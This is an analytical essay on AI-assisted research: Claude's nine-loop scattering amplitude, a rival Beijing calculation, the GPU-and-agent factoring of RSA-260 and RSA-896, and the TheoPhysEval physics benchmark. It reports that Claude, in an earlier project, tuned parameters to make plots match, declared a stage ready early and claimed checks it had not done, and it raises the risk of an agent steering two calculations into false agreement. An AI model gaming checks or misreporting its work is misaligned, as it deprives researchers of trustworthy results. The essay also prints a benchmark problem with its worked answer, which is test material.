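An agent could also steer one calculation towards the other. In Schwartz's project, Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. Nothing suggests that this happened in the nine-loop run, and it would be much harder with exact equations than with a plot. But if Claude had done it, the two answers would still agree, and a reader would have to check the logs to find out.

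### Dixon's two weeks of checking

Anthropic sent the result to Lance Dixon on 1 September, and after two weeks of checking he confirmed that it was correct. Dixon's group was well prepared to check it, because its own experiments with transformers had relied on having the tools to test any answer a machine might produce.

Neither 新智元 nor 张 lists the tests Dixon ran on Claude's answer. For the eight-loop amplitude, Dixon and Liu had tested five kinds of limit, which give an idea of what such a check can involve:

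- Two neighbouring particles travel almost in parallel.
- The energy is very high and the outgoing particles are widely separated.
- An intermediate particle becomes almost real, so the amplitude splits into simpler ones.
- The polygon formed by the particles' momenta crosses itself.
- The variables u, v and w all approach zero.

Physicists can predict at least part of the amplitude's behaviour in these limits without knowing the whole function. Comparing the result with these predictions can expose an error that both of Claude's routes shared, including one in the constants. But a limit only counts as a test if Claude had not already used it to determine an unknown.

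A finished amplitude is also much easier to check than to find. A wrong answer would have to satisfy many equations at once to pass, and anybody can test an answer against them without trusting whoever produced it. In his follow-up on 4gravitons, von Hippel writes that Anthropic "happened to pick a challenge that was particularly easy to verify". Since the files are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, other specialists can repeat Dixon's check or think of new ones.

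Dixon remarked that Claude's result also confirmed the group's earlier papers. A nine-loop answer built on them would probably have failed somewhere if one had contained a serious mistake.

### Payment, rivalry and unseen logs

Anthropic ran the calculation, chose to announce it and paid von Hippel to write about it. Von Hippel explains the arrangement on 4gravitons. He asked for payment because he is a freelance writer, and his rate was roughly in the middle of the range he would have earned from journalism in the same time. Anthropic could propose only light edits. It asked him to clarify a few points and add scientific detail, and he did not change his conclusions. He signed nothing, not even a confidentiality agreement, and does not expect a lasting business relationship.

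He also helped develop the method he was judging. He co-wrote the 2016 work on five loops and the 2019 paper on six and seven, so he is well placed to recognise the method when somebody else uses it.

Dixon was a competitor. The group had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023, and a colleague, Kyle Cranmer, wrote on X that Anthropic had scooped them. Cranmer was not very surprised, but wished the group had been able to put the time and resources into it. Dixon had no obvious reason to overlook a rival's mistakes, but may have been pleased to see the group's methods succeed.

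Von Hippel has not seen the logs of the run, but he gives several reasons for believing Anthropic's account. The physicists could look up details on the spot, they did not seem to be pushing a polished message, and what they described was roughly what he would have expected of Claude Science. He also says they used a public model, so other scientists will soon try similar problems and notice if Anthropic exaggerated. By 新智元's dates, Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, after the physicists had told von Hippel of their success. If so, they used the model shortly before its release, but anyone could try it by the time of the announcement.

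Specialists can test the files to see whether the amplitude is correct, even without the missing logs. But checking the claims about how little guidance Claude received and how much the run cost requires the logs, so for now those claims rest mainly on Anthropic's word.

### Result, budget and method

The answer to the result question is yes, because two routes gave the same answer, the leading specialist has checked it, and the files are public. The result also matters to people in the field, who had named it as a goal before Claude reached it. Von Hippel calls it "a significant next step in an ongoing research program" but much easier than a Millennium problem, one of the open problems in mathematics that carry a $1 million prize. That assessment seems about right, since the calculation adds one more loop in a simplified theory.

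The calculation also met the challenge's budget limit, as far as computing is concerned. The challenge didn't specify whether the limit covered running the AI, but the calculation meets it either way. An academic could afford both 96 processors for a week and an AI bill of $2,000 to $4,000, which is less than the annual travel budget in some research grants von Hippel has applied for.

The cost of human time is harder to assess. Dixon's check took two weeks and, if it filled most of those working hours, probably cost more than the computing. The physicists at Anthropic also spent time on the project, but the reports do not give their hours. Any failed attempts before the successful run would add to the cost.

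Dixon says that Claude used methods he and his collaborators had developed over the years, and that it gave the answer in the group's own format. Von Hippel says that several papers had already refined and explained the method.

Dixon and Liu had used antipodal duality to convert a finished form factor into an amplitude. Claude also used it at an earlier stage of the calculation, to shorten the search for the form factor. Specialists would have to judge whether anyone had described this use before. If nobody had, it is a useful improvement to a known method but well short of a new one. It does not explain the low cost of the direct route, which reached the amplitude without first finding the form factor.

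### Why a low cost did not require a new idea

Von Hippel's expectation that a small budget would force a new technique rested on three steps:

1. At nine loops, the known recipe needs more computing than an academic can afford.
2. An AI that succeeds with an academic's resources cannot simply have followed the known recipe.
3. It must therefore have found a new technique that avoids most of the computing.

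The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise was false. Claude followed the known recipe, and the processors for the direct route cost about $100. Von Hippel readily accepted this, writing on 4gravitons about the new technique: "In the end, it didn't need that."

His mistake is understandable, because he knew that the work in such calculations grows exponentially or faster with each loop, and it does. But work that grows this quickly can still be small at nine loops if it started small enough. To know whether nine loops required too much work, someone would have had to measure the work at seven or eight loops with a good program and extrapolate, and the challenge contained no such estimate.

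The kind of computing limit von Hippel had in mind may still exist a little beyond nine loops. With the textbook way of solving the equations, the work grows 64-fold with each loop. At that rate, a calculation that cost $100 at nine loops would cost $6,400 at ten and about $410,000 at eleven. The real growth should be slower with a good program. But if the challenge had asked for a few more loops, it might have been a real test of whether an AI could get around a shortage of computing power.

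Skilled labour seems to have been scarcer than computing at nine loops. Dixon compares the work to building a house of cards, because one wrong sign or faulty line of code can ruin the whole calculation. Von Hippel notes that the job would have needed only about a tenth of the computing if a person had written the code, since most of the bill came from running Claude. Anthropic in effect paid $900 to $1,900 on the direct route to replace weeks or months of careful programming.

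We therefore learn little from the run about von Hippel's larger worry, that an AI might do things that seem to require more computers than anyone has. No such limit existed at nine loops, so Claude did not get around one. Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that he did not learn much about the bigger questions, but he does draw one lesson from having put the limit in the wrong place: "If you think there's a limit, you need to argue for it."

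### What impressed the physicists

Dixon says that most theoretical physicists he knows had accepted that language models would change physics but did not know when. For him, the change came on 1 September. He was struck by how well Claude had mastered his papers from 2019 and 2023, which he thinks it may understand better than anyone except him and his co-authors.

Dixon calls it a great success that a language model can carry out a complicated recipe and organise the whole calculation. But he would be far more moved if a model proposed new physical principles or insights before people did. The nine-loop run was not a breakthrough by that standard, and he does not present it as one.

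Von Hippel was less surprised, because he had been following what scientists were doing with these systems. He writes that good AI systems for science can now carry out this kind of recipe consistently. He expects people who have not followed the field to be much more surprised, and he doubts that Anthropic could have done the calculation six months earlier.

There is a good case for being impressed even without a new idea, because in a long calculation even a small error rate at each step can make a correct result unlikely. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and every one has to be right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their own mistakes, so they do not need to be quite so accurate at each step if they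 are good at noticing errors.

Schwartz had found Claude much less dependable in a project that began in December 2025 with an older model, Opus 4.5. The plan had 102 tasks, and Claude said it was ready for the second stage after completing only seven of the 14 tasks in the first. It later claimed to have verified results that it had not checked. The whole paper depended on a formula that was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Claude corrected the formula after one instruction from Schwartz, but it had taken him hours to find that the formula was the problem. The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts, with Schwartz supervising throughout.

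Better models probably explain only part of the contrast between Schwartz's calculation and these several days of almost unsupervised work. Schwartz's calculation gave Claude few clear signs that it had gone wrong, so a plausible but wrong formula could go unnoticed for a long time. In the bootstrap, a wrong equation usually leaves the system with no solution, so an agent quickly learns that it has made a mistake and can look for it.

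## The same amplitude computed with a new method devised by people

Three physicists in Beijing reached nine loops at almost the same time as Claude, and soon went on to ten. Song He, a researcher at the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the work with two students, Xiang Li and Jirong Jing. They also used AI, but much less of it, and relied on a new method the students had developed together. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons, without naming them, that the group "got most of the result". The fullest account is by 韩, who interviewed Song He for *China Science Daily*.

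The group found the symbols of both six-particle amplitudes. In the maximally helicity violating (MHV) amplitude, which Claude calculated, two of the six gluons spin the opposite way to the other four when all six are counted as outgoing. In the next-to-MHV (NMHV) amplitude, three spin each way. The nine-loop run took no more than half a day for both together. After making the method more efficient, the group finished ten loops for both within a day. In 2019, Caron-Huot and colleagues had taken the NMHV amplitude only to six loops.

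### Sorting by symmetry from the start

The MHV amplitude stays the same when u, v and w change places. The simplest way to use this symmetry is as a final filter. At six loops, it cuts about 3,692 candidates to 567. But by then the computer has built and stored more than 3,000 candidates that the symmetry rules out.

Applying the filter earlier does not work, as the one-loop amplitude shows. The sum of its three dilogarithms is symmetric, and its differential is

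ln u · d ln((1−u)/u) + ln v · d ln((1−v)/v) + ln w · d ln((1−w)/w)

The logarithms ln u, ln v and ln w are not individually symmetric. A solver who kept only symmetric functions at weight one would be left with just ln u + ln v + ln w, and could not build the answer from that.

The alternative is to keep every function but sort the functions by how they behave when the variables change places. Take only the exchange of u and v. Any function splits into a part that stays the same and a part that changes sign:

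ln u = ½(ln u + ln v) + ½(ln u − ln v)

The rules of the bootstrap treat u and v alike, so the equations don't mix the two kinds of unknowns. A system with 2n unknowns, half of each kind, therefore splits into two systems with n unknowns each. A square table for the whole system has 4n² entries and a table for one half has n², so a computer that works on one half at a time needs a quarter of the memory. Solving both halves by the textbook method also takes a quarter of the time, because the time grows as the cube of the number of unknowns and 2n³ is a quarter of (2n)³.

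Using the full symmetry saves more. There are six ways to order u, v and w, and the mirror reflection doubles that to 12. If the unknowns were spread evenly over the different kinds of behaviour, the largest separate system would have a sixth of them. For 120,000 unknowns, the full table would take about 115 gigabytes and the largest system's table 3.2. Solving all the separate systems would take about 1/86 of the time. Real savings are probably smaller, since most entries are zero and a good program already exploits that.

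This is the general mathematics of splitting a problem by symmetry. 韩 describes the group's own version only in outline. Xiang Li and Jing used the symmetry relations between mathematical objects to break up the problem from the beginning, which reduced both memory use and repeated work. For example, once a computer has worked out the functions that belong to u, it can often get those for v and w by renaming letters. With this method, the group could construct the huge space of candidates on a single workstation.

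### What the people did and what the AI did

He told 韩 that the researchers proposed the algorithms and the method. The AI helped do the tedious calculations needed to impose physical conditions on the candidates, and helped automate parts of the process. In the other run, Claude chose the approach and wrote all the code.

He also warned that the half-day running time does not include preparing the algorithms, programs and input data, which took much longer. Zhenjie Li, a former doctoral student in the group, devised algorithms that made this kind of bootstrap more efficient. Xiang Li and Xuhang Jiang, a former postdoctoral researcher, then turned a long series of steps into reusable programs.

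The group had already applied the bootstrap to seven-particle amplitudes, which have a harder alphabet of 42 letters instead of nine, in *Heptagon Symbols at Five Loops and All-Loop Sequences* (He, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025). They now plan to add the new algorithm to AsymBoot, their automated software package, so that it can be reused in the next calculation of this kind.

Jing, who worked on the new method, had just finished an undergraduate degree at Ningbo University when the work began, and became a graduate student in September 2026. In He's view, AI can spare students some of the technical labour that used to take up much of their time, so they can start developing methods and interpreting results earlier. "What is scarce now is attention, scientific taste and judgement," He said.

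He stressed that the students had done more than use AI and ready-made tools. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but it is a supervisor's account of his own group's work. A record of what the researchers asked the AI and what it returned would be better evidence, as the logs would be for Claude's run.

### Symbols for two amplitudes or a function for one

A symbol leaves out constants such as π², so the one-loop amplitude and the same amplitude plus 5π² have identical symbols, although their values differ everywhere. The symbol alone is therefore not enough to calculate the amplitude's value at a given point. At nine loops, the missing terms can include π² times a function of weight 16, ζ(3) (the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + ..., about 1.202) times a function of weight 15, and so on to lower weights.

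Restoring these terms takes work but usually requires no new principle. *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD* (2026), on a similar calculation in the theory of real quarks and gluons, says that going from symbols to functions "poses no technical obstacle". Physicists need only know how the function behaves at the edges of its range, which is standard information. But that paper deals with two loops, and there is far more to restore at nine loops. For the eight-loop amplitude, Dixon and Liu had to determine another 53,033 unknowns.

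Claude's result is the larger achievement for the nine-loop MHV amplitude, because anyone who has the function can obtain the symbol by differentiating, while recovering the function from the symbol takes extra information. The Beijing group went further in two other directions, to the NMHV amplitude and to ten loops.

Whether the function or the symbol is more useful depends on what a physicist wants to do. Computing a numerical value requires the function, but the symbol is often enough for finding patterns. One of the most puzzling patterns in this theory is antipodal duality, which links the form factor to the amplitude. In *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability*, Dixon, Duhr and colleagues (2026) cite both Claude's result and the Beijing group's as having verified the duality at nine loops "with the aid of AI".

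They also describe where the duality may come from. A larger quantity, the form factor for four particles, seems to be unchanged when one reverses its symbol and transforms its variables in a certain way. It becomes the three-particle form factor when two of its particles travel in parallel, and the six-particle MHV amplitude when three do. The transformation exchanges these two situations, which would explain why the smaller quantities are related. But physicists have seen this property only in a restricted set of collisions, with checks through three loops, and they don't know its origin. High-loop results, which 韩 calls "theoretical experiments", are useful here because they show whether a pattern found in simple cases continues.

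The group's largest result is the ten-loop form factor, whose symbol has 538,819,472,142 terms. At 16 bytes each, they would fill more than eight terabytes. The number is at least plausible. The eight-loop symbol has 1,671,656,292 terms, so if the count grew by the same factor at each of the next two loops, that factor would be just under 18. The nine-loop symbol would then have 30.0 billion terms, which matches Pagès's figure.

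The Beijing group used the duality in the opposite direction from Dixon and Liu, obtaining the form factor from the amplitude. The ten-loop form factor isn't a test of the duality, because the group assumed the duality to get it. To test the duality, somebody would have to calculate the form factor independently.

The evidence that the results are correct is strongest for the nine-loop MHV symbol. The group put its files on Zenodo as "The symbols of six-gluon MHV amplitudes through nine loops", so anyone can compare them with the symbol of Claude's function. Agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between Claude's own two routes, because different people developed the Beijing programs, but it would not test the constants. Claude has no result for the NMHV amplitude or for ten loops to compare with, and 韩 mentions no outside check like the one Dixon made of Claude's answer.

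### One target and two routes

The two projects overlap in one target, the symbol of the nine-loop MHV amplitude, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Claude | Beijing group |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Nine-loop function for one amplitude | Nine- and ten-loop symbols for two amplitudes |
| Method | Known recipe | Bootstrap with a new algorithm |
| Work done by AI | Choice of approach, programming and calculation | Help with tedious steps and automation |
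| Reported time | Several days, including programming | At most half a day for nine loops, after years of preparation |

The symbol is unique once physicists have agreed on conventions, so if both groups are right, their files for this amplitude contain the same letters and coefficients. A reader couldn't tell from the files which came from a known recipe and which from a new method, or how much of the work an AI had done. However impressive the result, the reader would have to examine how each group did the calculation to find out.

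The novelty of the Beijing method is partly a matter of judgement. Splitting linear equations by symmetry is a standard technique in other parts of physics, and Claude also used symmetry to remove repetition in its form-factor route. Both groups started from the same general strategy, the bootstrap. The new element, according to He, is the use of symmetry at every step in building the candidates. That would be a new algorithm for a known strategy, which is a real advance but a smaller one than inventing the bootstrap. A specialist from outside the group would have to compare the algorithm with earlier programs to confirm that it is new.

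The two calculations don't show how much computing time the symmetry method saves, because they differ in other ways, any of which could account for much of the gap. Claude's code was in Python, which is often slow for this sort of work, while the Beijing programs had benefited from years of improvement. Claude also calculated the terms that a symbol omits. The size of the gap is itself uncertain, because the number of processors in the Beijing workstation is a guess. If it had 96, as many as Claude's direct route used, then taking half a day instead of a week was a 14-fold reduction in computing time, and for two amplitudes instead of one. To isolate the effect of the symmetry method, someone would have to run the same program on the same target with and without it.

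The comparison also doesn't show that people are better than AI at inventing methods. The researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for an amplitude, and the known method was good enough, so Claude had little reason to look for another. In the Beijing project, AI did some of the tedious work, so neither group worked entirely without AI, and nobody knows how long the students would have needed without it. Both projects are known because they succeeded, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

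The new method may matter more for future calculations. With the textbook way of solving the equations, the work would grow 64-fold with each loop, so a calculation that took half a day at nine loops would take 32 days at ten. The group needed one day, although part of that improvement came from further changes to the method between the two runs.

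## The RSA factoring records of September 2026

Von Hippel's challenge came without an estimate of how much computation it would take. Factoring large numbers is a much older test of computing, and specialists can predict the computation required fairly well.

RSA is an encryption method from 1977, named after its inventors Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. In 1991 the inventors' company published a list of such products and offered cash prizes for factoring them, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* The contest ended in 2007, so the team that later factored the 768-bit number missed a $50,000 prize, as Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge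 factored* reports.

People kept factoring the numbers on the list because doing so helps them judge how long a secure key must be. *New RSA number factored* warns that the names are confusing because some give the number's length in decimal digits and others give it in bits (binary digits). RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits.

The answers are very easy to check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two 135-digit factors. One factor begins with 6366 and ends with 919, and the other begins with 6472 and ends with 489. Since 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20 and 919 × 489 = 449,391, the product should begin with 4120 and end with 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can do the full multiplication almost instantly, whereas Dixon needed two weeks to check Claude's amplitude.

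### How the number field sieve works

The fastest known method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2021), in *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field*, lead up to it through an older relative, the quadratic sieve. Both look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. Take 1649:

41² = 1649 + 32

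43² = 1649 + 200

Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. The product 41 × 43 is 1763, which is 114 more than 1649, so 114² − 80² must be a multiple of 1649. That difference equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

The trick worked because 32 and 200 have no prime factors other than the small primes 2 and 5. The square in between, 42², is 1649 + 115, and 115 = 5 × 23 is useful only if another number divisible by 23 is found. Most of the effort in a large factorization goes into finding numbers whose prime factors are all small.

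The number field sieve does this in four stages:

1. **Polynomial selection.** The solver finds a polynomial that represents the number. For example, x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10 equals 1649 at x = 11. Each pair of whole numbers a and b then gives two fairly small numbers to test, a − 11b and a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³. The second comes from an enlarged number system called a number field. A good polynomial keeps both numbers small, which makes them more likely to split into small primes.
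2. **Sieving.** The computer goes through an enormous range of pairs and keeps those for which both numbers split into small primes. Each such pair is called a relation.
3. **Linear algebra.** The computer looks for a set of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times, as 2 and 5 do in 32 × 200. This means solving a huge system of equations in which only odd and even matter.
4. **Square root.** The computer takes the square roots of the two resulting squares and looks for a common factor, as with 34 and 1649. If it finds only a trivial one, it tries another set.

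The recipe is decades old. *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) describes a team that chose its polynomial from 14 candidates after extensive sieving experiments.

### Predicting the cost

Sieving takes most of the computing and repeats the same search over many separate ranges. A team can therefore sieve a small sample, count the relations it finds per hour, and work out how long the full search will take.

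To compare numbers of different sizes, specialists use a formula for how the cost grows:

cost ∝ exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

N is the number to be factored, and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The formula omits lower-order terms, so it can't be used to predict the running time in hours, but it gives a reasonable estimate of the ratio between the running times for two numbers of similar size. The expression in square brackets is about 54.84 for 829 bits and 56.74 for 896 bits. The difference is 1.90, and e^1.90 is about 6.7, so an 896-bit number should take between six and seven times as much work as an 829-bit one.

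Factoring an 862-bit number should take 2.6 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit number, according to the formula. Emmanuel Thomé, a French researcher who helped set the 829-bit record, told Scientific American to expect roughly three times as much, so the formula's estimate may be slightly low.

That record dates from 2020, when a team from France and the United States factored RSA-250. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts the total at roughly 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Sieving took 2,450 of these and the linear algebra 250. The team ran CADO-NFS, a free, open-source program, on tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months.

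The 768-bit record a decade earlier had taken about 2,000 core-years. By the formula, an 829-bit number should have needed about six times as much, but the 2020 team used only 35% more. Faster processors and better programs had therefore cut the core-years needed by a factor of about 4.5, long before coding agents existed.

### Two records in 16 days

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 and published a technical description six days later. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, an item by kjfriedo on the Czech technology site Root.cz, summarises that description. Lu used the number field sieve with a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS. The most demanding parts, including the sieving and the linear algebra, ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple operations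 at once.

Sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. The table for the linear algebra had about 656 million rows, averaging 150 nonzero entries each. The whole job took about 4,900 GPU-days: 643 for choosing the polynomial, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for linear algebra. The main computation lasted about two weeks, so it must have used more than 300 GPUs on average.

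Several copies of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, helped Lu write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation.

Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 on 19 September. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) writes that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously for the ten days.

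| | RSA-250 | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 829 bits | 862 bits | 896 bits |
| Work predicted by the formula, relative to RSA-250 | 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Computing reported | 2,700 core-years | 13.5 GPU-years | About 30 GPU-years |
| Duration | A few months | About two weeks | Ten days |

In both cases a person chose a famous target, and the agents worked on software for a method that specialists already knew. It is less clear how closely Lu and Weis directed that work. Kjfriedo and Eisele list what the agents did, but their lists do not show who thought of each improvement or how often a person had to correct the code.

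### Idle chips, better programs and the algorithm

Both factorizations ran on idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Lu says the RSA-260 job used spare or fragmented capacity that had no other use, at no marginal cost. There was some extra cost, because a busy chip uses more electricity and needs more cooling than an idle one, but it was certainly far below the market price, which Lu put at about $414,000.

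Using idle chips made the factorization cheaper for Cognition but did not reduce the computing required. An academic who had to rent the same GPUs would pay the full $414,000, or about $3.50 per GPU-hour. At that rate, RSA-896 would have cost about $930,000. Both totals cover only the calculation.

The saving in computing came mainly from moving the work to GPUs and programming them well. Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known methods. The 2020 figures allow a rough check. If RSA-260 is three times as hard as RSA-250, sieving it the old way would take 7,350 core-years, or about 64 million core-hours. At five cents per core-hour, that would cost $3.2 million. Lu's 3,813 GPU-days of sieving would cost about $322,000, a tenth as much. But this result depends heavily on the price of a core-hour, and at two cents the saving would be only fourfold.

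It is hard to say how much of this is due to the chips and how much to the programming, because the old program could not simply run on a GPU, and a GPU is of little use for sieving without a suitable program. A fair test would compare, on the same budget, the best existing CPU program on current processors, the agents' first working GPU version and their final one. The difference between the two GPU versions would show what the tuning achieved.

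GPUs had also been used for factoring before. In *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, Miele, Bos and colleagues (2014) moved one demanding step of the number field sieve to a graphics chip that could serve several ordinary processors at once. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs the quadratic sieve entirely on GPUs, and factored the 155-digit RSA-155 in about 700 GPU-hours. Specialists may still find something original in how Lu's or Weis's code arranges the work, but that would be new programming within a known method.

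Lu states clearly that there was no new algorithm, and nothing in the figures suggests that Weis used one. By the formula, RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years, and slightly faster chips or better code could easily explain the difference. Claude's nine-loop calculation also had a low cost without needing a new idea.

A new algorithm can have a much larger effect. In 1994 a team factored a 129-digit number with the quadratic sieve. Two years later, the RSA-130 team used the number field sieve to factor a number one digit longer in a fraction of the computer time.

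### Why the cost matters more than the factors

The factors of RSA-896 protect no secrets, and hardly anyone has a use for them, whereas a physicist can use a nine-loop amplitude to look for patterns in the theory. The factoring record matters because it shows roughly what it would cost to attack a real key, so the important question here is the budget.

Ivezic reports Weis's view that 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use, are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs. By the formula, a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one. Scaling up Weis's run gives about 900 GPU-years, or 33 days on 10,000 GPUs, at a market price of about $28 million. This estimate supports Weis's warning, but it is rough, because the machines doing the linear algebra must exchange a lot of data, and that step may be harder to scale up than the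 sieving. The 2048-bit keys in common use are in no such danger. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimates that they are about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896.

### A correct factor and a wrong guess about the method

Lu's announcement on 3 September consisted of a 130-digit number and the claim that it divides RSA-260, which anyone could confirm with one division. Lu said, perhaps as a joke, that the method was "good old paper and pencil", and another Cognition engineer suggested that Lu had spent at least seven months testing primes "by hand", with computers but without AI.

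Scientific American then reported that Lu had "seemingly" not used AI, but noted conflicting reports from Devin. The magazine presumed that Lu had picked primes at random and divided RSA-260 by each until one worked, though it left open the possibility of sieving or AI. Random guessing could not have worked, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. A computer testing a trillion of them every second would have tested a negligible fraction in the age of the universe.

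The answer was therefore beyond doubt for six days while a respected magazine was wrong about both the method and the role of AI. Nobody could have corrected either mistake by examining the factor, because its 130 digits would be the same whether they came from a new algorithm, an old one on borrowed machines, or a theft from the company that generated the primes. They would also be the same whether the work had cost $400 or $400 million.

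The relations from the sieving would show that somebody had done the sieving, because finding billions of them takes a great deal of computing even for a person who already knows the factors. Other people could check a random sample of the relations. To judge the method and the cost, they would also need the code and the logs, as with Claude's nine-loop run.

### New factoring methods in November

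Two later results do concern the method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor 1024-bit keys with fewer resources and also reduced the resources needed to forge signatures made with them. To confirm claims like these, cryptographers have to examine the procedure and compare the resources it needs with those of the best earlier attack, because a single multiplication cannot confirm them.

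The other result is theoretical. The formula for the number field sieve's running time relies on assumptions that seem to hold in practice but have not been proved. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that Cogentic, a Google system of many AI agents, found a factoring algorithm with a similar running-time formula, also with the logarithm of N raised to the power 1/3, that is proved without such assumptions. The best earlier proven result, from 1992, had the power 1/2, so its running time grows much faster. The new algorithm poses no practical threat to encryption.

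## TheoPhysEval: unpublished physics problems whose answers are already known

Anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 with a single multiplication, but few physics calculations are so easy to check. One solution, which FirstProof also used, is to ask an AI for a result that a specialist has already worked out but not yet published.

Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, tried this with one problem in the spring of 2026. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then recruited other physicists to contribute similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presented the resulting set of 50 that October.

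### Keeping the answers off the internet

An earlier test, CritPt (2025), also used unpublished problems so that models could not have memorised the answers. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares to entry-level research projects. The challenges break down into about 190 smaller tasks, so a marker can see how far a model got.

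Each TheoPhysEval problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The organisers also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon. In a blog post of 14 October that Kagan-Kans quotes, Raju wrote that contributors had to "sacrifice potential publication elsewhere" or do a small research project just for the test.

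Some contributors used results from their own notes, but more often they changed a problem from one of their recent papers. One such problem asks for the Page time of a black hole in four dimensions, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A published paper had done the calculation in five dimensions. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations become singular. Raju, who co-wrote the paper, needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before AI agents existed, other experts would have needed several days.

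The organisers call TheoPhysEval's problems "turn-the-crank" research, because known techniques are enough to solve them. The answers are new, and a few might be publishable, but none is a breakthrough. The organisers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of, and did not reject a problem because an AI could solve it. They wanted a fair sample of research calculations, but they recruited people they knew, and some fields produce such calculations more readily than others. There are seven problems in quantum field theory and two in particle physics.

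Some contributors used AI tools to work out their answers, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that an answer leaked into a model's training data. One solution was published after the experiments.

### A problem about finding microbes

One of the released problems is short enough to work through here. A microbial species has abundance X, which grows, levels off and fluctuates at random:

dX = X [1 − (X/K)^θ] dt + √σ X dW

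K is the level at which growth stops, θ controls how sharply growth slows near that level, and σ is the strength of the random noise dW. The problem compares θ = 1 with θ = 2, with K and σ chosen in each case so that the abundance has mean 1 and variance 1 in the long run. A biologist takes a sample of volume V and detects the species if the sample contains at least one cell. The task is to find how much larger the sample must be for θ = 2 than for θ = 1 to detect the species 95% of the time.

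The first step is to find how often each abundance x occurs in the long run. The standard equation for this gives a probability density

p(x) ∝ x^(2/σ − 2) × exp[−(2/(σθ)) (x/K)^θ]

For θ = 1, mean 1 and variance 1 require σ = 1 and K = 2, and the density is simply e^(−x). At abundance x, a sample of volume V contains no cells with probability e^(−Vx). Averaging this over all abundances gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−Vx) e^(−x) dx = 1/(1 + V)

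This must equal 5%, so V = 19.

For θ = 2, the same conditions give σ ≈ 1.26 and a density proportional to x^(−0.411) × exp(−0.147x²). The probability of an empty sample is very close to 0.565/V^0.589 when V is large, and falls to 5% at V ≈ 61.3. The answer is 61.3/19, or 3.2. The second species needs a larger sample because it spends more of its time at very low abundance, when a sample is likely to miss it.

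A correct answer does not guarantee that every step was right. There are two standard conventions for noise of this kind, Itô's and Stratonovich's, and the problem specifies Itô's. A solver who used Stratonovich's would get the wrong σ for both species but still get the correct ratio of 3.2, because fixing the mean and variance gives the same two densities under either convention. The wrong values would violate the problem's condition that σ be less than 2, which should alert a careful solver, but a grader who checked only the ratio would miss the error.

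### Marking by number

The organisers marked only final answers, almost all of them numbers. Many of the original problems required a formula, which is harder to mark because physicists can write the same formula in many ways. A language model could judge whether two formulas agree, but it might make mistakes. The organisers therefore supplied values to put into the formulas. In one problem, solvers must calculate how often axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons inside a material. The organisers added the strength of the interaction and other quantities, and asked for the rate at two axion masses.

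Even so, two problems turned out not to specify their conventions fully, and the organisers had to accept more than one answer.

Each agent tried the problems once with web search and once without. It worked on a virtual machine with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, usually for at most eight hours, and received no hints.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Model cost with search | Cost per correct answer |
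|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 | $2.37 |
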